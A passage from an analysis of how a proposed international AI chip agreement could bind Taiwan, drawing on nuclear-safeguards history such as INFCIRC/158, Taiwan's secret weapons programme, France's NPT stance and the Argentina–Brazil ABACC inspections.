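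Between these two positions, a government can refuse to call Taiwan a state and still hold that an agreement with it is binding. Article 3 of the Vienna Convention recognises that states make agreements with "other subjects of international law" and preserves the legal force of those agreements, although the Convention does not govern them. The Commission's principles contain no similar provision for declarations made by an entity that is not a state. They do allow a state to make a promise to such an entity, as Jordan did in 1988 when it gave up its claims to the West Bank in a declaration addressed partly to the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Netherlands could therefore bind itself to keep supplying Taiwan while Taiwan is under inspection, without taking a position on its status.

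For most purposes, the parties could treat Taiwan's promise as binding without settling the question. The answer would matter in a dispute, because only states can bring or defend cases at the International Court of Justice, and Taiwan has no access to it. An inspection agreement could instead provide for arbitration, which does not require both sides to be states. Sudan and a rebel movement that had become its partner in government used arbitration in 2008 to settle the boundaries of the Abyei region.

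### Recognition and the AIT–TECRO form

Governments that deal with Taiwan worry, with some basis, that signing an agreement with it might count as recognition. In 1929 a US appeals court held that the United States had recognised Chiang Kai-shek's government, partly because it had signed a treaty with it. But implied recognition requires a clear intention to recognise, and as Hsieh notes, each government interprets its own intention. If a government says it upholds its one-China policy, its agreements with Taiwan do not amount to recognition. Hsieh also argues, however, that Taiwan's many trade and investment agreements, taken together, make it less clear whether it has been recognised.

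Courts do not always follow their government's position on whether Taiwan is a state. After a Singapore Airlines jet crashed in Taipei in 2000, courts in Singapore and Canada had to decide whether Taiwan had state immunity from lawsuits. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a bilateral agreement with Taiwan showed only cooperation, not an intention to recognise it. The Canadian court found that Taiwan met the criteria for statehood and granted it immunity. A party that signed an inspection agreement with Taiwan could reduce the risk of a court treating the agreement as recognition by stating in the text that it did not affect the party's position on Taiwan's status.

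The United States avoids the question by having other bodies sign its agreements with Taiwan. Since it ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) have concluded about 370 agreements, including one on civil nuclear cooperation in 2014. Both offices are technically non-governmental organisations, and some scholars have asked whether agreements between such bodies can bind two governments. Hsieh answers that no government has challenged these agreements in practice, and that governments treat them "as if they were binding".

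The wording also avoids sensitive points. The first agreement under the US–Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade, signed in June 2023, describes Taiwan's territory as the territory its representative office represents, so the parties did not have to specify boundaries. It also lets the two offices designate government agencies to act for them, which allows American and Taiwanese trade officials to deal with each other directly. An inspection agreement could use the same arrangement to let the US Commerce Department work directly with Taiwan's economy ministry.

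The basis for this form of agreement in US law is the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The Act applies US laws about foreign countries to Taiwan and keeps earlier agreements with Taipei in force unless they are lawfully terminated. Hsieh gives the example of a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation from the 1940s that is still valid. The Act also channels the US government's dealings with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and subjects AIT's agreements to the same congressional review as a government agency's.

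The Act does not settle which agreements Congress must approve. The Biden administration believed the 2023 trade agreement could take effect without a vote because it did not change tariffs. Congress disagreed, as *The United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement and Congress Enacts Law* (Cogan, 2023) explains. Without recorded dissent, Congress passed a law that set conditions for the agreement's entry into force and for negotiating later agreements under the same initiative. President Biden signed the law in August 2023 but called some of its provisions unconstitutional and said he would treat them as non-binding.

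That law covers only agreements under the trade initiative, so an agreement on chip inspections could revive the dispute. Congressional approval would be worth seeking anyway. Hsieh argues that President Trump cannot abandon the 2023 agreement because Congress has written it into law, whereas a later president could more easily drop a deal that rested on executive authority alone. Taiwan's legislature can also cause delays. By May 2026 it had not voted on the trade agreement the two sides had signed that February.

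An agreement between AIT and TECRO would still bind only Taiwan and the United States. The Coalition Technical Body's inspectors would have no rights of their own until the Body also signed it or made a separate agreement with Taiwan.

### Binding companies through domestic law

Taiwan can make a treaty's rules binding at home even if no depositary accepts its ratification. It has done this with the UN's two main human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Taiwan's government, as the Republic of China, signed both in 1967 but had not ratified them when it lost its UN seat. In 2009 its legislature approved ratification and passed an act to implement the covenants. The president signed the instruments of ratification, but the UN Secretariat would not accept them.

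The act took effect that December regardless. It gives the covenants' rights provisions the force of domestic law and gave government bodies two years to bring their laws and practices into line. It also requires the government to report on its own compliance. The UN committees that examine such reports would not take Taiwan's, so the government invited independent experts, several with long UN experience, to hold a review in Taiwan. The first was in early 2013, and others followed in 2017 and 2022. Taiwan has since passed similar acts for UN conventions on women, children, disability and corruption.

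The reviews gave outsiders detailed information about Taiwan's conduct but no power to change it. In March 2013 the experts recommended that Taiwan stop executions as a step towards abolishing the death penalty, but it executed six people in April.

A chip statute would have an advantage over the covenants because it would mainly control a handful of companies, and a government can control companies more readily than it can restrain itself. The statute could require TSMC to declare its output, admit inspectors and refuse orders from unmonitored buyers, with criminal penalties for executives who disobeyed. Taiwan has used its export laws in this way. Kassenova describes a Taiwanese trading company that supplied computers to North Korea's weapons programmes in 14 transactions in 2006 and 2007, and cites a press report that Taiwan indicted two people over illegal exports to North Korea. The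 goods had already been shipped, so an AI agreement would also need inspections.

A statute would bind Taiwan's chip companies, but the government could repeal it without breaking any promise to other governments. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but only if the state is a party to that treaty. If Taiwan also declared that it would keep the statute in force, the declaration would bind the government, and repealing the statute could breach it.

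### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind states that have refused to join a treaty. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions, and it can order measures against anything it finds to be a threat to peace. It has used this power to impose general rules, such as Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires states to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups.

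A similar Security Council resolution on AI chips would bind South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands even without their consent. It would need votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If the United States and China led the agreement, they would still have to persuade the other three that chip production could threaten peace. They would also have to overcome the objection, which some governments raised against Resolution 1540, that the Council should not act as a world legislature.

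The Council would be less useful for binding Taiwan, because its decisions bind UN members and Taiwan is not one. Kassenova describes Taiwan as "technically outside the reach" of Resolution 1540. China would veto any text that treated Taiwan as a state. It might accept one that called Taiwan a province of China, but Taipei would reject that description. The Council could reach Taiwan indirectly by ordering UN members not to supply equipment to any plant that refused inspection, wherever it was. That would bind the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan would have to decide whether it could manage without ASML's equipment.

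### Obligation and compliance

Legal doctrine can establish whether a government has an obligation, but not whether the government will honour it. Egypt promised free navigation through the Suez Canal in a 1957 declaration, but went on barring Israeli ships for years, claiming that the state of war with Israel justified this. France did stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1974, as it had promised. But it had said in the first of its statements that its weapons programme was advanced enough to move to underground testing, so keeping the promise probably required little sacrifice.

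Taiwan is the opposite case, with weak obligations and good conduct. In a 2012 index of nuclear security by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, it scored 100 out of 100 for its domestic legislation on securing nuclear materials and for adopting and complying with safeguards. Its overall score was only 55, according to Kassenova, partly because the index also counted international legal commitments and the implementation of Resolution 1540, where Taiwan's status lowered its score. Taiwan's treaty obligations alone would not have shown how well it was controlling its nuclear material.

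## The closest historical case: nuclear safeguards in Taiwan

Most of what outsiders know about Taiwan's nuclear material comes from inspectors. The IAEA has had the right to inspect in Taiwan since 1964, and it kept that right after Taiwan lost its UN seat and IAEA membership and after the United States ended diplomatic relations. During the same years, Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. The case is therefore evidence of how an inspection agreement with a government excluded from the UN and the IAEA works when that government cheats.

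### An agreement that outlasted recognition

In July 1955 the United States and the Republic of China (Taiwan) agreed to cooperate on civil nuclear energy. The United States would supply equipment and material, and Taiwan would use them only for peaceful purposes, subject to checks by American officials. In September 1964, less than four weeks before the People's Republic of China tested its first atomic bomb, the two governments transferred responsibility for these checks to the IAEA, whose safeguards combine accounting for nuclear material with inspection and surveillance.

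When the Republic of China ratified the NPT in 1970, it agreed to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country. It had not yet concluded the required agreement with the IAEA when it lost China's UN seat in October 1971. It had only item-specific safeguards, which cover listed materials and facilities. These applied to a research reactor that Taipei was buying from Canada, under an October 1969 agreement, and to American supplies, under the 1964 agreement.

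The IAEA's Board of Governors had already approved a replacement for the 1964 agreement in February 1971, while the Republic of China was still a member. The three parties signed it in Vienna on 6 December, six weeks after the vote in New York, and Taipei was out of the agency before the end of the month. This trilateral safeguards agreement is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/158. Some accounts, including Kassenova's, date it to 1964, the year of its predecessor.

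The safeguards agreement INFCIRC/158 lasts only as long as the nuclear cooperation agreement between Washington and Taipei, so it could have lapsed when the United States recognised Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act kept both agreements in force. The cooperation agreement at the time dated from 1972 and had replaced one from 1955. AIT and TECRO signed a new one in December 2013, and it took effect in June 2014. Article 15 names it as the successor to the 1972 agreement for the purposes of INFCIRC/158, which allowed the inspections to continue.

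Taiwan had meanwhile accepted more intrusive inspections. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which governments can add to their safeguards agreements. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to places where the government has declared no nuclear material. The agency wrote it after discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who visited only declared sites.

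Taiwan could not conclude a protocol of its own, so it exchanged letters with the IAEA. In March 1998 the head of the agency's safeguards department proposed to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council that the protocol's measures apply in Taiwan. The chairman accepted in June. According to the White House package, Taiwan's was the first nuclear power programme in which the agency used these measures.

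### How INFCIRC/158 works

The IAEA published the full agreement in *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). Taipei promises in Section 2 not to use anything on the agency's list "in such a way as to further any military purpose", and the agency promises in Section 4 to apply safeguards to the listed items.

Sections 9 to 13 govern the list. When nuclear items arrive in Taiwan from the United States, the two governments jointly notify the agency, normally within two weeks. The agency then has 30 days to list the items or to reply that it cannot safeguard them. After that, the list expands without any further agreement:

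- Nuclear material joins the list if anyone processes or uses it in listed equipment.
- Plutonium made with listed items counts as listed from the moment it forms. If Taipei and the agency disagree about the amount, the agency's figure applies until they settle the matter.
- A building counts as a listed facility for as long as it contains listed equipment or material.

Suppose American uranium fuel went into a reactor that Taiwan had built by itself. The reactor would be a listed facility while the fuel was inside, so the agency could inspect it. The plutonium that formed in the fuel would be listed too. Under Section 16, Taiwan could move the spent fuel to a new laboratory only after the agency had accepted the laboratory for listing.

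Similar wording could cover chipmaking equipment. If ASML shipped an EUV machine to a TSMC fab in Tainan, the fab would be a listed facility while the machine was there. Every wafer the machine exposed would also be listed, and a packaging plant would be a listed facility while it held dies from those wafers. Because every new advanced fab needs EUV machines, a short list of machines could soon cover most advanced production in Taiwan.

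But such a list gives inspectors no right to search for what is missing from it. A secret packaging line would be outside the agreement until it received a listed die, and its operator would be unlikely to report receiving one. INFCIRC/158 had the same gap. If Taiwan built a plant to extract plutonium and equipped it from unlisted sources, the plant would not become a listed facility until safeguarded fuel entered it.

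Section 24 contains mostly the agency's standard rules for inspectors. The agency normally gives a government advance notice of an inspection, but it need not do so at facilities where it has a right of access at all times. Taipei also had to grant inspectors the agency's usual privileges and immunities, although it was about to lose its membership.

Under Section 23, if the Board of Governors finds a breach, it calls on the government to correct it immediately. A government that fails to do so within a reasonable time faces the penalties in the agency's Statute, which include the loss of assistance and a report to the UN Security Council. The Statute also provides for suspension from membership, but that cannot affect a government that has already lost its membership.

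Sections 6 and 7 give the United States a fallback. It had its own right to inspect under the 1955 agreement, and it agreed only to suspend that right while the IAEA was inspecting. If the IAEA's Board decides that the agency can no longer safeguard an item, the item automatically comes off the list and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The agency may also give the United States what it knows about the item.

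A similar fallback in an AI agreement would partly solve the problem of China's veto. If a disagreement between its two leading members stopped the Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft agreement from inspecting TSMC, American inspectors could take over under an agreement between AIT and TECRO. China would have little reason to trust their reports, however, so the coalition might still break up even if inspections continued.

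Any party can take a dispute to binding arbitration under Section 29. If one side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Taiwan cannot bring a case to that court, but it could still get a tribunal under this clause. A government cannot use arbitration to delay inspections, because Section 30 lets the Board carry out its decisions while a dispute is pending.

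Section 33 lets any party end the agreement on six months' notice, but the agreement would remain in force for plutonium produced in Taiwan until the agency released the material from safeguards. A chip agreement could use the same kind of clause to keep track of AI chips made while it was in force, so that a producer could not build up a stock under inspection and then withdraw to use it freely.

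### From listed items to everything in Taiwan

INFCIRC/158 applied only to what the United States supplied and what was produced from it. Other exporters had to ensure that their nuclear goods would be under safeguards, but they had no agreement with Taiwan that provided for this. Without one, American companies would have had a monopoly on nuclear exports to Taiwan.

Washington solved the problem with a legal fiction that let other countries' supplies count as American. Washington and Taipei reported these supplies to the IAEA as American even if they had never entered the United States. The White House package lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as countries with such arrangements. Taipei also agreed to treat everything nuclear already in Taiwan as if it had come from the United States. As a result, an item-specific agreement covered all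 the declared nuclear material in Taiwan.

The Dutch government could use the same fiction for chips by treating ASML's machines as American supplies. The Netherlands would then not need its own inspection agreement with Taipei, but the United States would gain a large say over Dutch exports. In the nuclear case, Washington attached conditions to stop foreign suppliers from using its agreement to undercut American companies. A similar power over chip equipment would be more contentious, because the United States is trying to move advanced chip production to its own territory and could withhold consent to slow TSMC's expansion in Taiwan.

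Until 2014, Taiwan accepted the wider coverage in practice, but the State Department's assessment in the package found that it had "no apparent legal obligation" to accept comprehensive safeguards, apart from how it understood its own duties under the NPT. Article 10 of the 2014 agreement created that obligation by making IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan a condition of cooperation. It also requires the measures in the Model Additional Protocol for everything transferred. An annexed minute treats all existing material and equipment as if it had been transferred, and both sides must consent in writing before anything new enters Taiwan or is made there.

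Article 7 regulates materials and also bars Taiwan from enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and reprocessing spent fuel (separating out the plutonium). Both processes have civilian uses, but each can also yield material for a bomb. Taiwan agreed to do neither, and the United States agreed to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel from abroad.

The agreement also tightens the American fallback. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason, the two sides must immediately arrange equivalent safeguards. Until they do, American inspectors may enter every place they need to see to account for the material, and may install their own monitoring devices. TECRO cannot unreasonably object to individual inspectors. If Taiwan materially breaches the safeguards, the United States can demand the return of everything it has supplied, at fair market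 value. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, but the main controls continue for as long as relevant material or equipment remains in Taiwan.

A chip agreement could copy the rule that controls continue after the agreement ends, and the neutral wording about Taiwan's territory, which the 2023 trade agreement also uses.

### Whether Taiwan is bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty

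Governments disagree about the status of Taipei's 1970 ratification. The United States told Congress in 2014 that it regards the authorities on Taiwan as "bound by" the treaty. Taipei says it will continue to meet the obligations of a state without nuclear weapons. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) states that Taiwan ceased to be a party after 1971. It adds that Taiwan promised in the trilateral agreement to keep abiding by the treaty. But the text of that agreement, INFCIRC/158, contains no such promise and does not mention the treaty.

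Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in 1992, when it called Taipei's ratification of the treaty "illegal". It objected to Taipei acting in China's name, and the inspections continued. China had reason to want them, since it strongly opposed a Taiwanese bomb. American and Chinese officials even exchanged limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2018 Institute for Science and International Security history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker.

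The IAEA lists the island as "Taiwan, China" and, under a decision of its Board, describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. This wording lets China sit on the Board without accepting that the inspections make Taiwan a state, and Taipei admits the inspectors despite the label.

Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan as a model but overlook the 1970 ratification, which weakens their parallel in one respect. The United States still relies on that ratification when it says that Taiwan is bound, but it would have nothing similar to rely on under an AI agreement.

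The parallel is stronger for the inspections, because they grew out of a supply agreement rather than the treaty. That agreement was signed 13 years before the treaty opened for signature, and Taipei never concluded the safeguards agreement that the treaty required. Taiwan would probably have had inspectors even if it had never ratified the treaty.

A more serious difference is the order of events. The IAEA's Board approved INFCIRC/158 while Taipei was still a member, so after 1971 the agency only had to continue an existing arrangement. The Coalition Technical Body would need to make a new arrangement with a government it had never recognised, and China could veto it. The 1998 letters are a closer precedent, because China had been a member of the agency for 14 years by then and the agency still extended its inspections in Taiwan. But the letters built on an existing agreement, and two officials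 settled the matter by correspondence.

### The secret weapons programme

Taiwan began a nuclear weapons programme, the Hsinchu Project, shortly after China's first test in 1964, according to Taipei Times (1999). The first trilateral agreement was then only weeks old, so safeguards did not deter Taiwan from starting the programme.

The research reactor from Canada became central to the programme. It was the same model as the one that supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and it was under IAEA safeguards throughout. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes a declassified document from November 1972 in which US intelligence estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Analysts judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but doubted that it would decide to test one or build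 a stockpile.

Taiwan lacked a way to reprocess the reactor's fuel. In October 1973 American officials learned that Taipei had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. They sent a team of experts, and Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. But William Gleysteen, the deputy head of the US embassy, told Washington he could not guarantee that nobody in Taiwan would pursue it.

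He was right to be cautious. In the summer of 1976, US embassies reported new talks about buying a reprocessing plant. Around the same time, Rudolf Rometsch, the IAEA's head of safeguards, inspected the Canadian reactor and nearby laboratories and found signs of possible secret reprocessing. The laboratories belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), the government's nuclear research centre. In late August, the Washington Post reported that Taiwan was reprocessing fuel. Rometsch told American diplomats that he had not said this to the reporter, only that reprocessing could eventually take place there.

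His distinction was legally important because INFCIRC/158 does not ban reprocessing, and a laboratory that could separate plutonium in future was not evidence that Taipei had diverted any. In September 1976 the State Department therefore went further than the safeguards agreement and insisted on a promise that no reprocessing would take place in Taiwan. Taipei replied in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave the American ambassador his personal assurance. A few days later his cabinet repeated the promise in public.

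In October Chiang offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. The ambassador, Leonard Unger, thought having resident experts might give the impression that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA, but he saw the offer as an opening for regular visits by American teams.

Between January and April 1977, an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activities at INER. Washington demanded that the institute redirect its research towards power generation, and Chiang accepted in April. In the summer of 1978, American inspectors found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he again assured Washington that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

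Taiwan had by then given written or public promises in three consecutive years, each followed by new evidence or new suspicions. The 1976 note was clear, specific and authorised by the head of government, but Taiwan's leaders either were willing to break it or could not control their own scientists. Burr leaves both possibilities open, since American officials suspected that some scientists remained interested in weapons despite the politicians' promises.

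### The 1980s and the end of the programme

The documents Burr published cover the 1970s much better than the 1980s, for which the main source is the history by Albright and Stricker. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave that history two stars out of five but credited it with adding to the record of Cold War cases.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the 1977 demands became a secret agreement that temporarily halted the weapons work but left ambiguities that Taiwan could exploit. Scientists continued to run computer simulations and test conventional explosives, which the programme could present as civilian research or ordinary military work. They did not plan a full nuclear test, partly because the island was too small to hide one. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons within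 three to six months of a decision to do so. The military believed it could not hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that.

During these years Taiwan was also building a secret reprocessing plant. The Institute for Science and International Security credits the IAEA with detecting suspicious work at several key points, but says the agency also missed some and was working under a "weak safeguards agreement". Neither the IAEA's inspections nor the American visits had ended the programme.

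Some of what the United States knew by 1987 came from Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and INER's deputy director, who was an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In January 1988 he and his family disappeared while on holiday and resettled in the United States. Many accounts say he had been spying since the 1970s. Albright and Stricker dispute this. If they are right, Washington had at least one other source for its earlier intelligence. They say he acted because he feared the programme would provoke a war with China. Taiwan issued a warrant for his arrest, and many people there regarded him as a traitor.

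Soon after Chang left, American officials visited INER and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Burr reports that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, but the hot cell broke its earlier commitments. The Reagan administration made Taiwan dismantle it and close the Canadian reactor, and had the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign a memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Workers also filled the secret reprocessing plant with concrete. The basic steps took less than a year, although removing most of the reactor's spent fuel took longer.

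The IAEA's Board never formally found that Taiwan had breached its safeguards agreement, so nobody used the penalties in Section 23. Inspectors produced some of the early evidence, an informant helped expose the later work, and American pressure ended each round. This suggests that inspectors under a chip agreement need the right to visit undeclared sites, which the IAEA gained in Taiwan in 1998, and that the parties should protect company and ministry insiders who report violations.

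### Why American pressure worked

Taiwan gave in even though its conflict with China remained unsettled. It depended on the United States for weapons, for the enriched uranium in its power reactors and for goods that its industries could not easily buy elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that Taiwan could not resist this leverage, and that powerful allies may have more of it than they believe. Burr (2007) was less optimistic about repeating the success, and thought the case offered little encouragement to anyone hoping for quick results with Iran, which did not depend on the United States.

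The United States and Taiwan depend on each other for chips. Cutting off nuclear trade with Taiwan in 1977 would have lost American reactor builders some sales, but Nvidia could lose most of its supply if Washington cut off chip equipment today, so Taipei would have reason to doubt the threat.

The two cases also involve different concessions from Taiwan. In the nuclear case, Taipei gave up a weapon it did not yet have and kept a power programme that the United States helped to supply. A limit on AI chips could shrink an existing industry with many workers and shareholders. Chiang could also agree to American demands in private, and, as Burr points out, his authoritarian government did not have to consider public opinion. A Taiwanese president today would have to defend such concessions to voters and to a legislature that another party might control.

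In some ways, though, a treaty on chips would be easier to enforce. A small group of scientists ran Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme at a government institute with close links to the military. But TSMC is a listed company with foreign shareholders, and its customers know roughly how many chips they have ordered. A secret production line large enough to matter would need machines from ASML, which keeps engineers on hand to service them.

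Taiwan's record shows that an international body can inspect a government that most of its members do not recognise, and can keep doing so for more than half a century. It also shows that the inspections can continue while China is a member of that body, though nobody could have been sure of either point before 1971.

We cannot tell from the same record which part of the arrangement mattered most, because inspections, American pressure and secret intelligence all acted on the same government at the same time. The programme did not restart after 1988, but that year Taiwan lost the reactor the programme depended on, and over the next decade Taiwan became a democracy. Kassenova adds that Taiwan had a commercial reason to behave well, since American and Japanese export laws take into account a buyer's record on weapons proliferation. Any of these factors might have been enough to prevent a restart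 without the IAEA.

The case is also a poor guide to what would happen if the Netherlands or South Korea refused to join. Taiwan accepted intrusive inspections from the United States, whose support it could not replace. The Netherlands and South Korea have formal alliances and would have less to fear from a quarrel with Washington.

### Inspections after the reactors closed

Taiwan's conduct since the 1990s has been good. By 2014, when the White House wrote to Congress, the IAEA had repeatedly concluded that all nuclear material in Taiwan remained in peaceful use, and had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The agency continued to reach this conclusion, the strongest it makes, for "Taiwan, China" into the 2020s. Hunter, in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, sees no signs that Taiwan will acquire nuclear weapons.

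Taiwan has a nuclear expert at its representative office in Austria to deal with the IAEA, which is based in Vienna. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Council as Taiwan's nuclear regulator, says on its *IAEA* web page (updated December 2025) that the expert helps arrange routine and unannounced inspections. The commission can therefore work with the IAEA every day without either side having to resolve Taiwan's status.

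The power plants that the agreement helped to supply are no longer running. In 2011 Taiwan's six reactors, at three sites, produced about a sixth of its electricity. They shut down one after another as their licences expired, the last at Maanshan in May 2025. The government halted work on a fourth plant, at Lungmen, when it was almost complete, and it never opened. In August 2025 most voters in a referendum favoured restarting Maanshan, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. Taipower, the state utility, has since studied a restart.

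Inspectors still have work to do because the spent fuel, which contains plutonium, remains in Taiwan. But while the reactors are closed, the United States cannot pressure Taiwan by threatening to withhold fuel. If the reactors stay closed and Taiwan keeps admitting inspectors, its need for American fuel will no longer explain its cooperation, though its need for American weapons still might.

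## Other nuclear cases: France, Argentina and Brazil, and India

Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors although other governments exclude it from most treaties. France, Argentina, Brazil and India could all have joined the NPT when it opened in 1968 but refused, so they are a better guide than Taiwan to how the Netherlands or South Korea might behave if either decided to stay outside an AI agreement.

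Under the treaty, states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts comprehensive safeguards. France could have joined and kept its arsenal. India, Argentina and Brazil would have had to renounce nuclear weapons, and they objected to a treaty that let five countries keep theirs.

### France's promise and its exports

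On 12 June 1968 Armand Bérard, France's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that France would not sign the treaty. According to the United Nations record, he argued that the real problem was the existence of nuclear weapons, and that confirming the monopoly of the countries that had such weapons would not solve it. But he promised that France would behave in this field exactly as the treaty's parties did.

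Other governments accepted his promise. A British minister repeated it to Parliament a week later, according to Hansard (1968). *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), an internal French Ministry of Foreign Affairs note from July, records that the nuclear powers were satisfied and that nobody had criticised France for abstaining.

France gave up little by making the promise. As a party, it would mainly have had to give no other country nuclear weapons or help in making them, and to export nuclear material and equipment to countries without such weapons only under safeguards. In 1967 Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy commission, had advised against signing but recommended a public statement that France would not help others to get the bomb. He described not helping others as French policy since 1958.

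No outside body was responsible for checking whether France kept its word. France signed a safeguards agreement in 1978, which came into force in 1981 according to the IAEA, but it covered civil nuclear material in France and did not regulate French exports.

Those exports grew quickly in the 1970s. According to *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar 2019), France's share of the nuclear plants exported to non-communist countries rose from 5.5 percent in 1965–69 to 18 percent in 1975–79. *Oil for Atoms* (2022) explains the sales to Iran and Iraq largely by the rise in oil prices. France needed oil and a way to pay for it, and in February 1974 the shah of Iran suggested exchanging Iranian oil for French reactors. Iraq then obtained a French reactor too. Both countries were parties to the NPT, so the treaty allowed France to supply them under safeguards. Israel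 nevertheless considered the Iraqi reactor dangerous and bombed it in 1981.

A sale to Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty, tested France's promise most severely. In 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, Pakistan ordered a plant from a French company to separate plutonium from spent fuel. France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement for the plant in March 1976. When Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, objected, the French foreign minister replied that the sale followed the principles that the main nuclear exporters had worked out in London. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976) summarises his reply.

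The minister had a reasonable legal argument. The NPT requires safeguards on the items a party exports, but not on everything else in the buyer's country. France could therefore meet the exact terms of its promise and still sell a plutonium plant to a government that wanted a bomb.

Treaty parties behaved in much the same way. West Germany ratified the NPT in May 1975 and about a month later agreed to sell a package including enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which was also outside the treaty. Sarkar finds that Washington had more success restraining France, which was outside the treaty, than West Germany, which had joined. The French state controlled its nuclear industry, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with the United States. In West Germany, many companies took part in the trade, the ministries responsible favoured exports, and Washington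 had little to offer in exchange for restraint.

### How the United States brought France into export controls

Some treaty members had formed a committee to agree on common export rules, but France could not take part because it had not signed the treaty. The United States therefore organised a separate group that did not require treaty membership. It met in London from 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with France as the only member outside the treaty. France insisted that decisions be unanimous, that they not apply to existing contracts, and that members be free to leave.

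France also received favours in return. In May 1976 Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford to let an American company sell France a supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme, a sale that US policy had until then prevented. He argued that this could make France more cooperative on export rules. The United States also decided to allow a French reactor sale to the Soviet Union and to relax its control over French reactors built under American licences.

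A new French council brought the atomic energy commission's exports under political control, and in December 1976 France stopped selling reprocessing plants. It also guaranteed fuel to countries that bought its reactors, so that they would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. According to The Press's *French nuclear decision* (1976), the contract with Pakistan was apparently exempt.

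Giscard preferred that the buyers cancel existing contracts themselves, because France would then owe its companies no compensation and he would not appear to be giving in to Washington. South Korea cancelled its order for a reprocessing plant in January 1976 under American pressure. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew in 1978, leaving the plant partly built. Pakistan had trouble completing it, according to the National Security Archive. France and Pakistan argued about money for years until France agreed to pay compensation, according to a British diplomatic record in NonPro Archive's *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540* (2023).

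According to the same record, France later became much stricter. In February 1990 it agreed to sell Pakistan a nuclear power plant, but it then refused to discuss the sale further unless Pakistan joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards, which was more than the treaty required exporters to demand. According to NonPro Archive's *France Signed the NPT* (1992), France itself joined on 3 August 1992, 24 years after Bérard's speech.

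If the Netherlands promised to act as the parties to an AI agreement do, its promise would have the same weakness as the French one, because it could be no stricter than the parties' own rules. If those rules covered only new sales, ASML could still deliver machines its customers had already ordered. However, the French case shows that exporters can coordinate without all joining the same treaty. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could form a group for chipmaking equipment even if the Netherlands rejected the wider agreement.

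### Mutual inspection in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil objected to the NPT partly because it would have stopped them from developing nuclear explosives for civil purposes such as excavation. Both later built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and each worried about the other's program. Relations improved in the 1980s as civilian governments replaced military ones, and the two countries' presidents visited each other's once-secret plants.

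In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil set up a common accounting system and began inspecting each other's facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they created a joint agency to run the system, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). They signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that December. It came into force in March 1994, a year before Argentina joined the NPT and four years before Brazil did.

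ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. At a Brazilian enrichment plant, for example, the operator records how much uranium enters, leaves and remains, and Brazil's nuclear authority sends the figures to ABACC. Argentine inspectors then check the records, count and weigh the containers, take samples and make sure nobody has broken the seals. During the visit, they work for ABACC, not for their own government. If some uranium is missing, ABACC asks Brazil to explain.

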